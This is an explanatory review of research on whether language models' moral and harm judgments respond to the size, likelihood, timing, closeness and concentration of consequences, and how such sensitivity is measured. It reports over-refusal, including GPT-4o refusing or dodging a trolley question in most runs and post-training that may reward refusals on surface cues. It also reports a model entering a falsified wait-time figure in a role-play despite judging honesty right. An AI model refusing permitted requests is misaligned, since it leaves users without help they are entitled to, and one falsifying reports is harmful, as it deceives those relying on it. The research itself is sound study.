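# Do language models' harm judgments track the size, likelihood, closeness and timing of consequences?

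## What a harm judgment is and which features of consequences it can follow

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. People ask them for moral advice and for help with things that could hurt someone, so their answers often ought to depend on how bad some harm would be. A harm judgment is any such answer, whether it is a rating of how wrong or harmful something is, a choice between harmful options, or a decision to refuse a request.

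Suppose the manager of a small factory asks a model to help write a letter asking the safety inspector for six more months to replace a corroded valve. If the valve fails, solvent runs into a stream and whoever drinks from it falls ill. The letter can stay the same while the consequences change. One person could drink from the stream, or a thousand could. The failure could be certain or a one-in-a-million event. The illness could strike tomorrow or in fifty years. The person downstream could be the manager's sister or a stranger. The same total damage could also fall on one household that loses $100,000 or on 100,000 households that lose a dollar each.

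Most people would expect a sensible adviser to react differently to at least some of these versions. Researchers test whether a model does by changing one feature, holding the others fixed and comparing the answers.

### Ratings, choices and refusals

A rating puts a number on an act. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models score short stories on separate scales for wrongness, deserved punishment, harm, consequences and intention. Across several model families, stories that a model scored as more harmful also got higher scores for wrongness and punishment. Because the model produced both the harm and wrongness scores, this finding shows that they are related but not whether either follows the harm in the story.

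A choice makes the model pick one of two actions. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. Their illustration is a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. They put each dilemma to a model 60 times, over three phrasings and both orders of the options, and took the share of runs in which it broke the rule. Then they changed the story and took the difference:

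shift = P(break the rule | changed story) − P(break the rule | original story)

A model that breaks the rule in 30 percent of runs for the stranger and 42 percent for the child has a shift of 0.12. Most shifts across the 22 models tested were between 0.05 and 0.15.

A refusal declines all or part of a request because fulfilling it might cause harm. Refusing a request that is harmless, or whose benefit plainly outweighs its risk, is called over-refusal. Refusals are what users encounter, but they are also the coarsest of these outputs. A model might refuse the factory manager's request in both the one-victim and the thousand-victim versions, even if it would rate the two very differently.

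A model's judgment can also differ from its action. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave small open models 248 scenarios twice, once as an observer who says which option is right and once as the person who acts. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would bring a bonus that saves Dana's job. Ai2's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but in Dana's place it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act with a single letter. Letting it think about the stakes first moved its actions back toward its judgment.

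A result about how closeness affects models' moral reasoning may not carry over from one kind of question to another. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varied severity and closeness together and asked models what would be right, what people would do and what they would do themselves. When models predicted people's behavior, greater closeness strongly raised the weight they gave loyalty in their reasons. It had a smaller and less regular effect on their reasons for what was right or what they would do themselves.

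### How training could create a sensitivity or dull it

In pre-training, the first of two broad training stages, an algorithm adjusts a language model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next fragment of text. Developers don't set out to teach the model ethics at this stage, but the text is full of people reacting to harm, in news reports, court judgments, triage rules and forum arguments. A model that predicts such text well has probably learned that a thousand poisonings draw stronger words than one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers identified moral categories in a model's internal activity with simple linear methods, which suggests that statistical learning can produce moral abstractions without explicit moral lessons. It also cites evidence that these abstractions are brittle, with gaps between a model's principles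 and its verdicts on concrete cases. A model can also learn people's blind spots from the text, for example if newspapers give one trapped child more space than a statistic about thousands.

Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Typically the model first imitates sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then learns to produce answers that raters prefer. The best-known method for this second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It would make a model more sensitive to consequences if raters reward a careful weighing of risks, but less sensitive if they reward a refusal whenever the topic looks dangerous. In the second case, the model can earn its reward by responding to surface cues, such as the word "solvent", however many people would be affected.

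*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, argues that this dulling happens. It gave models a utilitarian instruction and four dilemmas (Switch, Push, Lifeboat and Transplant), each of which trades one life for five. The models' answers still varied along what the paper describes as a gradient of harm, and models tended to avoid direct personal harm even where the instruction called for the least total harm. The paper interprets this as a trained aversion to anything that resembles harm. However, a principled objection to killing with one's own hands would produce much the same pattern, and the answers alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

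Meta and Ai2 each post-trained a model from the same pre-trained Llama 3.1 weights. Reblitz-Richardson found the gap between judgment and action in Meta's model but no detectable gap in Ai2's, so pre-training can't explain the difference. In earlier work, the same researcher traced moral comprehension to a broad representation that forms during pre-training, and refusal to a thin control that forms later and uses only a narrow part of that representation. If that holds for larger models, a model could rate two harms very differently and still refuse both alike. But neither finding is a direct measure of sensitivity to severity.

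Older, tentative evidence also suggests that post-training does not reliably bring models' judgments closer to people's. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with human participants on stories from psychology experiments. Agreement with people on 62 moral stories fell from 32 to 20 percent between a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on instructions and a later version with RLHF, while agreement on stories about causation rose from 38 to 41 percent. Both models are now obsolete, and the margins of error on the two moral figures overlap.

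### Jones's moral intensity

The features in the factory example come from business ethics. In 1991 Thomas Jones objected that existing models of ethical decision-making did not distinguish grave acts from trivial ones. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* recounts his contrast between releasing a dangerous product and stealing office supplies. Jones proposed the concept of moral intensity, which covers the features of an issue that make it morally pressing. *The Strategic Samaritan* (Jordan, Diermeier and Galinsky, 2012) traces the idea to proportionality, a principle in moral philosophy that ties a person's responsibility to such things as the kind of harm, its certainty and the person's influence over events. Jones expected people to more readily notice a moral issue, judge it, form an intention and act when its intensity is high.

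The table paraphrases Jones's six definitions as quoted in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*. Its last column comes from *Moral Intensity* (Kusyk and Schwartz, 2025), which sorted 125 empirical papers by how each component related to people's ethical decisions.

| Component | Jones's definition | Link with people's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Total harm (or benefit) to all the victims (or beneficiaries) of the act | Consistent |
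| Probability of effect | The chance that the act takes place, combined with the chance that it causes the predicted harm | Moderate |
| Temporal immediacy | Time between the present and the onset of the consequences; less time means more immediacy | Moderate |
| Proximity | The agent's feeling of social, cultural, psychological or physical nearness to the victims | Weak |
| Concentration of effect | For a given total harm, higher when fewer people bear it | Moderate |
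| Social consensus | How far people agree that the act is wrong | Consistent |

Magnitude includes how many people suffer and how badly each one does. Jones's definition of probability has two parts, and both matter when a model decides whether to refuse, because the person asking may never act on the answer and the act may not hurt anyone. Concentration can only be compared between cases with the same total harm, and the comparison is easy to get backwards. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* describes a crash that kills ten people as more concentrated than one that kills five, but the crash with ten deaths has a greater magnitude.

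Social consensus differs from the other five components because it describes opinion about an act. The valve can poison a thousand people whether or not anyone agrees that delaying the repair is wrong, so consensus falls outside a study of consequences. It is also hard to vary in a short story, and *The context of AI transformation* cites this difficulty in explaining why its experiment left consensus out. Leaving it out is still a limitation, because consensus is one of only two components with a consistent link to people's decisions, and Jordan and colleagues mention a factor analysis in which it correlated highly with magnitude. So a model whose ratings rise with severity may partly be reproducing how strongly its training text condemns the act.

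### Psychological distance

Construal level theory groups probability, immediacy and proximity together as kinds of psychological distance, which is how far something feels from the here and now in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Trope and Liberman set out the theory for time in *Temporal Construal*, and *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) applies it to all four dimensions. Its central claim is that people represent distant things more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. By the same logic, people would think of a poisoning fifty years away as "an environmental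 risk" and of one tomorrow as a particular person being sick in their kitchen, and the abstract version may well move them less.

The largest test of the theory found little support for it. Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. They measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 on abstraction, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and likelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance had an effect of −0.27, opposite to the theory's prediction, but this shrank to practically zero when the researchers adjusted for the abstract answers also sounding more positive. Participants did notice the distances, so a weak manipulation probably doesn't explain the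 results. The experiments tested only whether distance increases abstraction, and distance could still change moral judgments in some other way. But there is now little reason to assume that closeness, delay and probability all work through one mechanism, or that a model which gives less weight to strangers will also give less weight to later harms.

It is also unclear where closeness should be measured from for a language model, which has no sister or home town. In an experiment, the closeness is between two people in the text, such as a factory manager and the manager's sister. Jordan and colleagues did something similar with human participants, varying how close a company was to disaster victims instead of how close the participants were. They expected the same psychology to apply in both cases, an assumption that is reasonable for people but much more speculative for models.

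### Expected harm

Magnitude and probability combine into a single quantity. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possibilities. Say the old valve has a 90 percent chance of holding, a 9 percent chance of a slow leak that makes 10 people ill, and a 1 percent chance of a burst that makes 1,000 people ill. Then

expected harm = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.9 illnesses

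Of those 10.9 expected illnesses, 10 come from the outcome with a 1 percent chance. Someone who considers only the most likely outcome sees no harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that very small probabilities cannot rationally be ignored when the stakes are high or the population is large. For example, a one-in-a-million risk of illness to each of 50 million people comes to 50 expected illnesses.

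The calculation needs a common unit, which is easy to find when every outcome is the same illness but hard when one outcome is a death and another is a lost job. It also leaves out closeness and concentration, so ten equally bad illnesses count the same whether they affect sisters or strangers. Delay affects the result only if someone chooses to discount later harms or if the extra time changes the odds, for example because somebody might fix the valve first.

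### Three senses of tracking

In the weakest sense, a model's judgment tracks a feature if the judgment changes when only that feature changes, and by more than it would if the question were reworded or asked again. Models can fail even this test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that people consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. The study tested four models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models had matched people's judgments well on 30 familiar scenarios, so overall agreement with people is poor evidence of tracking.

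A change in a model's answer can also mislead, because a model can respond to talk of consequences when the consequences themselves have not changed. One of Sauter and Schirmer's variations spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life", but keeps the available actions, the number of people and the core outcome the same. Most models still shifted toward breaking the rule, and on average this variation shifted them more than the emotional or relational ones did.

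Tracking in the right direction also requires a judgment to become more severe when there are more victims or the harm is more likely. People sometimes get this wrong. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* describes an experiment by Daniel Bartels in which almost half the participants preferred saving 225 of 230 lives to saving 230 of 920. The right direction for closeness, delay and concentration is disputed, since whether a sister's illness should count for more than a stranger's is a moral question that no experiment on models can answer.

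The most demanding sense of tracking is tracking in the right proportion, which requires a standard for what proportion is right. If the standard is expected harm, then certain illness for 10 people should weigh the same as a 1 percent chance of the same illness for 1,000. Ratings are a poor test of this. A model might rate the badness of one death 6.1 out of 7, a thousand deaths 6.6 and a million deaths 6.7. These ratings rise with the number of deaths, as they should, but a seven-point scale has no room for a thousandfold increase. The small differences could therefore reflect either a sensible way of fitting large harms onto a short scale or near-indifference to the extra deaths. Choices between two harms are a better test, because a researcher can raise the number of victims on one side until the model switches, and the switching point gives an exchange rate between the harms. With refusals,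 proportion can show only in which requests the model refuses. By the expected-harm standard, a model that refuses to help with something that has a 1 percent chance of making 1,000 people ill should, if nothing else differs, also refuse to help with something certain to make 10 people ill.

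## How sensitivity to consequences is measured

To test whether a model's judgment changes with the number of victims, a researcher writes several versions of one story that differ only in that number. In the story of the corroded valve, the failure could make 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people ill. The researcher gives the model each version in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and asks it to rate from 1 to 7 how wrong it would be to delay the repair.

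Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the researcher asks each question many times and averages the answers. (Some researchers read the model's probability for each possible answer directly, which saves the repetition.) Say the four averages are 4.2, 4.8, 5.4 and 6.0. These invented ratings fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 4.2 + 0.6 × log₁₀(number of victims)

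The model's sensitivity is the slope, 0.6 points per step, where each step is a tenfold increase in victims. For delay, a step could be ten more years before the illness starts. For a yes-or-no choice, the slope is the change in the share of "yes" answers per step.

If the researcher collects 50 answers per copy and they typically differ from their average by 0.8 points, chance will move each average by about 0.8/√50 = 0.11 points, so a step of 0.6 is easy to detect. But this shows only how the model responds to this one story. More answers to one dilemma reveal almost nothing about the others, so Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, calculated the margins of error from at most 18 dilemmas, despite collecting 1.35 million answers from ten leading models.

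### Scales, forced choices and budgets

A forced choice between two harms has no maximum score, unlike a rating scale, but each answer carries less information. A researcher can also give the model a budget, for example $100,000 to divide between two leaking plants, one endangering 10 people and the other 100. An even split would suggest that the numbers did not affect the model's answer. A split in proportion to the people at risk, about $9,000 and $91,000, may not be the best answer either. If every dollar lowers each exposed person's risk equally at either plant, all the money should go to the plant endangering 100 people. The prompt therefore has to specify how much each dollar reduces the risk at each plant.

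Choices can also hit a ceiling. Imagine that a model's inclination to recommend an immediate repair rises by exactly one unit with every tenfold increase in victims, and that an S-shaped (logistic) curve, P = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns an inclination x into the probability of recommending it. The visible effect then depends on where the story starts:

| Inclination before and after the increase | Probability before | Probability after | Visible change |
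|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 → 3 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 → 5 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The sensitivity is identical in all three rows, but a researcher who starts with a horrifying story and collects 100 answers per version would probably miss it in the last row and conclude that numbers don't affect the model's judgments.

A near-zero average effect is informative only if the model could have gone either way. Huang measured the effect of a question's wording and found almost no average effect for either GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so wording could easily have changed its answers but didn't. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and in Huang's fitted curve its near-zero average came from two large effects in opposite directions.

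### One at a time or side by side

People can ignore a number when they judge one option alone but use it when they compare two. In the 1990s the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the smaller, intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee called these two formats separate evaluation and joint evaluation.

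His explanation was that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see the second dictionary. Likewise, "300 people could fall ill" may sound about as bad as "30 people could fall ill" when different people read each one, but obviously worse when the same person reads both.

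Researchers can give a model each version of a scenario in its own conversation (separate evaluation) or two versions in one prompt (joint evaluation). They have also tried joint evaluation on models using scenarios with identified victims. A model that rates the versions about the same separately but chooses correctly between them jointly can evidently use the number but doesn't do so unprompted. However, if only the number differs in a joint evaluation, the model can infer that the number is supposed to matter. Separate evaluation is closer to ordinary advice, since most users describe one situation and ask about it, while joint evaluation is closer to triage or budgeting.

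### Labels, order and the word "no"

A forced choice is only useful if the model responds to what the options describe. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran an earlier study that asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In that study's scenarios, the option that spared the larger group was "Case 1" 6,256 times and "Case 2" 2,086 times. A program that always answered "Case 1" would have spared the larger group three times out of four and appeared sensitive to group size.

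When Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a small Llama 2 model reversed almost all its apparent preferences, because it now picked "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer. They then balanced the scenarios and gave them to four models in 16 forms that varied features such as labels, order and punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 forms for 12.6 percent of scenarios, and each of the others did so for less than 2 percent.

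Oh and Demberg's conclusion that these models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas seems too strong. Many of the dilemmas set several traits against each other, and a small change to the question will flip the answer of a model that is nearly undecided. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, so it responded more steadily to the number of lives than to age or fitness. Still, the results show that a model's values can't be inferred from a single form of the question.

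A model's answer to a yes-or-no question can depend on how the question is worded. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether the manager should report the valve and when asked whether the manager should keep quiet about it, and no view about the valve explains both answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, looked for this pattern by rewriting dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation. The models leaned toward "no", while people's answers changed much less with the wording. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing, even when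 acting might help more people, which is called omission bias. Both biases also appeared in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit.

A model with omission bias, a preference for inaction, will seem insensitive to group size if acting saves the larger group in every story, and very sensitive to it if inaction always does. The fourth study suggests that chatbot fine-tuning is a cause, since the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases and the version without that fine-tuning had neither. This is consistent with the concern that post-training can make a model respond to the form of a question at the expense of its content.

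Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a bias toward "no". When Braun turned English questions with neutral A and B options into yes-or-no questions, the answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model. These were older models, but Huang's 2026 results show that newer ones still have such biases, which differ between models. Huang varied the answer word, the printed order and the verdict separately, and scored the bias for each from −1 to 1. With its thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared nearly unbiased on the usual flipped questions, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed.

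Small changes to a question can determine whether a model answers it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested GPT-4o on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. GPT-4o said yes in only 14 percent of runs when asked "Should I pull the lever?", mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent. It said yes in 99 percent when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich treats the two questions as equivalent, although an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. That difference hardly explains an 85-point gap, especially since GPT-4o said yes every time when the "Should I" version described the scenario in full instead of just naming it.

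The date of a test can also affect the result. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had produced a yes to the original prompt in 30 percent of runs. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model, caused the difference, but could not confirm it. A researcher who tested a prompt with one victim on the first date and a prompt with a thousand on the second could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the number of victims.

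### Responding to the wrong words

A model can also respond to text that has nothing to do with the decision. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant texts and pictures, such as a description of a picnic or a photograph of garbage. They placed the texts before moral questions and measured how far the probability of each answer shifted. In scenarios where both actions broke some moral rule, the average shift was between 10 and 21 points. The largest average shift in any of their experiments was 48 points, in judgments of other people's everyday behavior. In the text experiments, the models from three of the four families had only three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the strongest systems may not show shifts of the same size.

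Much of the effect came from adding any text at all. When one action was clearly better, unpleasant texts lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing it by almost 30 percentage points compared with no added text. Compared with neutral text, the drop was at most 9 points for any model. Researchers can easily add unpleasant text by accident when they write a sensitivity test. For example, a version with a thousand victims may also mention crowded hospitals and weeping families, so they can't tell whether the model responded to the number or to the unpleasant details.

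Models can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring small changes in wording that greatly alter a scenario's meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* made small edits to 30 scenarios and compared ratings on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The edits changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, but those of a mini version of GPT-4 by only 0.42. One pair of scenarios directly varied the consequences: a parent leaves children alone in a car on a hot day for either two hours or two seconds. People's average rating rose from −3.35 for two hours to −1.87 for two seconds, while the model's rose only from −3.90 to −3.65.

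A ceiling effect can't explain the model's response here, because the edit made the act milder and the scale had plenty of room in that direction. Some of the other edits, such as one about an "elderly mosquito", were so strange that a model might reasonably have taken them for typos, though the instructions stated that strange wordings were intentional. Llama 3.1 70B moved by 1.18 points, almost three times as much as the GPT-4 model, so the failure varied a lot even among older models.

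### Rankings that go in circles

An exchange rate between harms assumes that a model's choices fit a single ranking. If a model judges harm A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of severity scores can reproduce its choices. Choices without such cycles are called transitive.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. Each model judged six groups of violations at different levels of severity, in two presentation orders, making 60 sets of choices. A set passed a weak test if, for every pair, the model gave at least half the probability to the choice that matched one fixed ranking, and 36 sets passed. Only eight passed when the threshold was nine tenths, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of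 cycles (where A is judged worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A), in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Averaging over both orders is the usual remedy for order effects, but Wasson and colleagues found that it can produce a ranking the model never had. Four of the five models had a tidy ranking once the researchers averaged all their choices. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Invented percentages show how this can happen:

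| Judgment | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

With the first order, the model usually ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. With the reversed order, all three preferences flip. Averaging the two results gives a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

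This experiment used different kinds of violations, such as cruelty and disloyalty, which are harder to rank than ten and a hundred cases of the same illness. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. So the result doesn't show that models would rank victim numbers inconsistently. Still, researchers who report an exchange rate should check that the models' choices are transitive before averaging them.

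### Written reasoning

Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a chain of thought before answering. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios three times with this mode on and three times with it off (or, for one model, at its minimum). The majority verdict changed between modes in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be noise, because repeated calls in the same mode gave different verdicts on up to seven of the 100 scenarios.

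With thinking off, the five models disagreed on 21 scenarios. Turning thinking on raised the average number of agreeing pairs of models on those scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected the scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so a second measurement would probably have shown more agreement even with thinking off, and the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Thinking may also reduce the influence of irrelevant details. DeepSeek's verdicts varied with traits such as nationality or religion in three of ten sets of scenarios without thinking and in one of ten with it, but these counts are very small.

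The amount of "thinking" also varied widely between models. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning, and Qwen wrote an average of 2,639. Claude's steadiness may only reflect how little it reasoned. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5 percent of calls at its low-effort setting. When models reasoned substantially, the largest wording biases shrank, but some smaller ones persisted.

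Madur's comparison can't show whether reasoning changes sensitivity to consequences, because a model could become twice as responsive to victim numbers without changing any of its yes-or-no verdicts. A test would need to measure how much the model's judgments shift as the consequences change, both with and without reasoning. The chain-of-thought experiments on identified victims come closer to this.

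### Ratings and later decisions

Even a precise rating may poorly predict what a model would decide. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has a history, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness, and Patient A has no such history. The researchers ran seven of the models both with and without thinking, for a total of 19 configurations, and compared them with people in an earlier study.

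Models and people rated Patient B almost equally responsible for the behavior, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale, but they allocated the kidney very differently. Among people, 67.6 percent gave it to Patient A. Reasoning models did so in 9.4 percent of cases and other models in 24.7 percent, and most configurations nearly always chose to decide at random. A researcher with only the responsibility ratings would have expected models and people to make similar allocations.

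Hosseini and colleagues make a good case that holding a patient highly responsible but still choosing at random reflects a different view of fairness rather than inconsistency. Models rated the unfairness of allocation based on past behavior at 5.6 out of 7, while people rated it at 3.9. In their written reasoning, most of the models that chose this way acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. The pattern held when the researchers asked the allocation question alone and when they reworded the random option. Thinking led most models to attribute more responsibility to the patient, but it did not lead them to use that responsibility in their allocation.

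Since the experiment varied responsibility, it doesn't establish whether ratings of harm predict decisions about harm. It does show that "how responsible is this patient?" and "who should get the kidney?" are separate questions, so a researcher who wants to predict a model's decisions has to ask it to decide. Models' views of what is right similarly differ from their predictions of what people do. *Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, found a related mismatch in four models, which rated choices between two sacred values, such as worker safety and the environment, as difficult but chose with more certainty than people do.

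### Controls for a sound test

A sound test of the valve story would start with a pilot to find versions on which the model is nearly undecided. The main experiment might use four victim counts, 20 stories, three wordings, two option orders and two opposite questions ("approve" and "oppose"). That makes 960 prompts, or 9,600 answers at ten per prompt. Action should save the larger group in half the stories and inaction in the other half. Some prompts should use neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", since Huang's hidden bias appeared only with neutral labels.

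Some prompts should change a number that doesn't matter, such as the valve's serial number. If the judgment rises as much when the serial number goes from 10 to 1,000 as when the number of victims goes from 10 to 1,000, the model is responding to large numbers in general. Other prompts should have an obvious answer, to check that the model can follow the task. Oh and Demberg included scenarios in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody, and the models passed this check with high accuracy. All versions of a prompt should match in length and emotional tone.

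Researchers can avoid labels by letting the model answer in its own words. Huang did this in a separate experiment and had models from two families classify which action each answer favored. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored, and the results closely matched the model's own ratings. Researchers should count refusals and unclear answers separately, because Himmelreich found that dropping or merging them can create an apparent moral difference.

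The analysis should report the slope for each wording and order before averaging, and base its margin of error on the number of stories. It should also record the exact model version, the date and how much the model actually reasoned, and repeat part of the test on another day. A comparison with people should use the same wording and format, whether the stories are judged separately or together. Agreement with people doesn't prove that a judgment is good. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and criticized the field for focusing on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. Human judgment is a particularly doubtful standard for victim numbers, because people often get them wrong.

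## The number of people harmed

People often respond weakly to the number of victims, so a model that learned from their writing might do the same. The best-known example is a 1992 study, reissued as Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (2010), *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Researchers told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Three groups read that the ponds killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and they offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. This is an example of scope insensitivity, in which a judgment changes little or not at all when the size of the problem changes greatly.

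Exxon held the copyright to the study, and governments could use surveys like this one to price the damage from oil spills, including Exxon's 1989 spill in Alaska. The economist Richard Carson and others replied that people in many such surveys do offer more to prevent larger losses, and they blamed many of the failures on poor questionnaires. The bird questionnaire, for example, also described the three losses as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three similar problems. Carson's reply shows that people can respond to the size of a loss, but not that they respond in proportion. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and $120 to save 200,000 is responding to size, but offers only 1.5 times as much to save 100 times as many birds.

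Other experiments keep the number of people saved fixed and vary how many others are in danger. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports two such experiments, in which participants judged the same rescue less beneficial when more people were at risk. In a third, participants set the minimum number of lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. They set it much higher for a disease with more potential victims. The researchers call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way an added candle is easier to notice in a dark room than in a floodlit one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes evidence that compassion soon levels off, and sometimes falls, as the number of victims grows.

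Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, attributes the leveling-off to how often people encounter death tolls of different sizes. In his model, people judge a toll by comparing it with others they remember. Most deadly events kill very few people, so a rise from 1 death to 10 moves a toll past many remembered ones, while a rise from 100,000 to 100,009 moves it past almost none. Suppose tolls of n deaths occur with a frequency proportional to 1/n. The number of remembered tolls up to N is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of N, so each tenfold increase passes about the same number of remembered tolls. Language models learn from many of the same news reports, so they might acquire a similar curve, though this is a conjecture.

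### Gifts from a five-dollar budget

In an early informal test, the tester told GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, that a problem was making some share of a company's employees lose one day of work a week, and asked what share of revenue the company might spend to solve it. Once the problem affected more than 25 percent of employees, the answer stopped changing. It also barely changed if the affected employees couldn't work at all. But when the tester asked all the questions in one conversation, the answers did grow with the problem. The test is now mainly of historical interest, since it covered one scenario and one long-obsolete model.

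Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran a much larger study, with ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as well as two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each with and without post-training. All ten experiments use a design that psychologists have used on people. The model is told that it has just earned $5 for completing a survey and can donate any of it. In the first seven experiments, the money goes to Save the Children for a food crisis in southern Africa and Ethiopia, and in the last three it pays for medical treatment. The model reads a description of who needs help, picks a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5, rates reactions such as sympathy on a short scale, and briefly explains its choice.

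Raiyan used several paraphrases of each description and asked each version of a question three times with almost no randomness in the model's word choice and ten times with more. A program extracted the dollar amounts and discarded answers it couldn't read, leaving 51,955 answers. The pooled results give each model equal weight, regardless of how many usable answers it gave.

The money is hypothetical, and a model has no other use for it. In nine of the ten experiments, the instructions also cast the model as a participant in a behavioral economics study and told it to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that gives less to larger groups may be accurately imitating a human donor, and it might give different advice to a charity that asked where to send its money.

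In the victim-count experiment, the prompts described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million hungry children in Mali. Half the prompts gave only the number, and the others added a comparison, such as "enough to fill a large football stadium" for 100,000. Across 2,492 answers, the average gift fell 28 percent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million. That is an average drop of about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. The comparisons raised gifts somewhat for the two largest groups but did not remove the decline.

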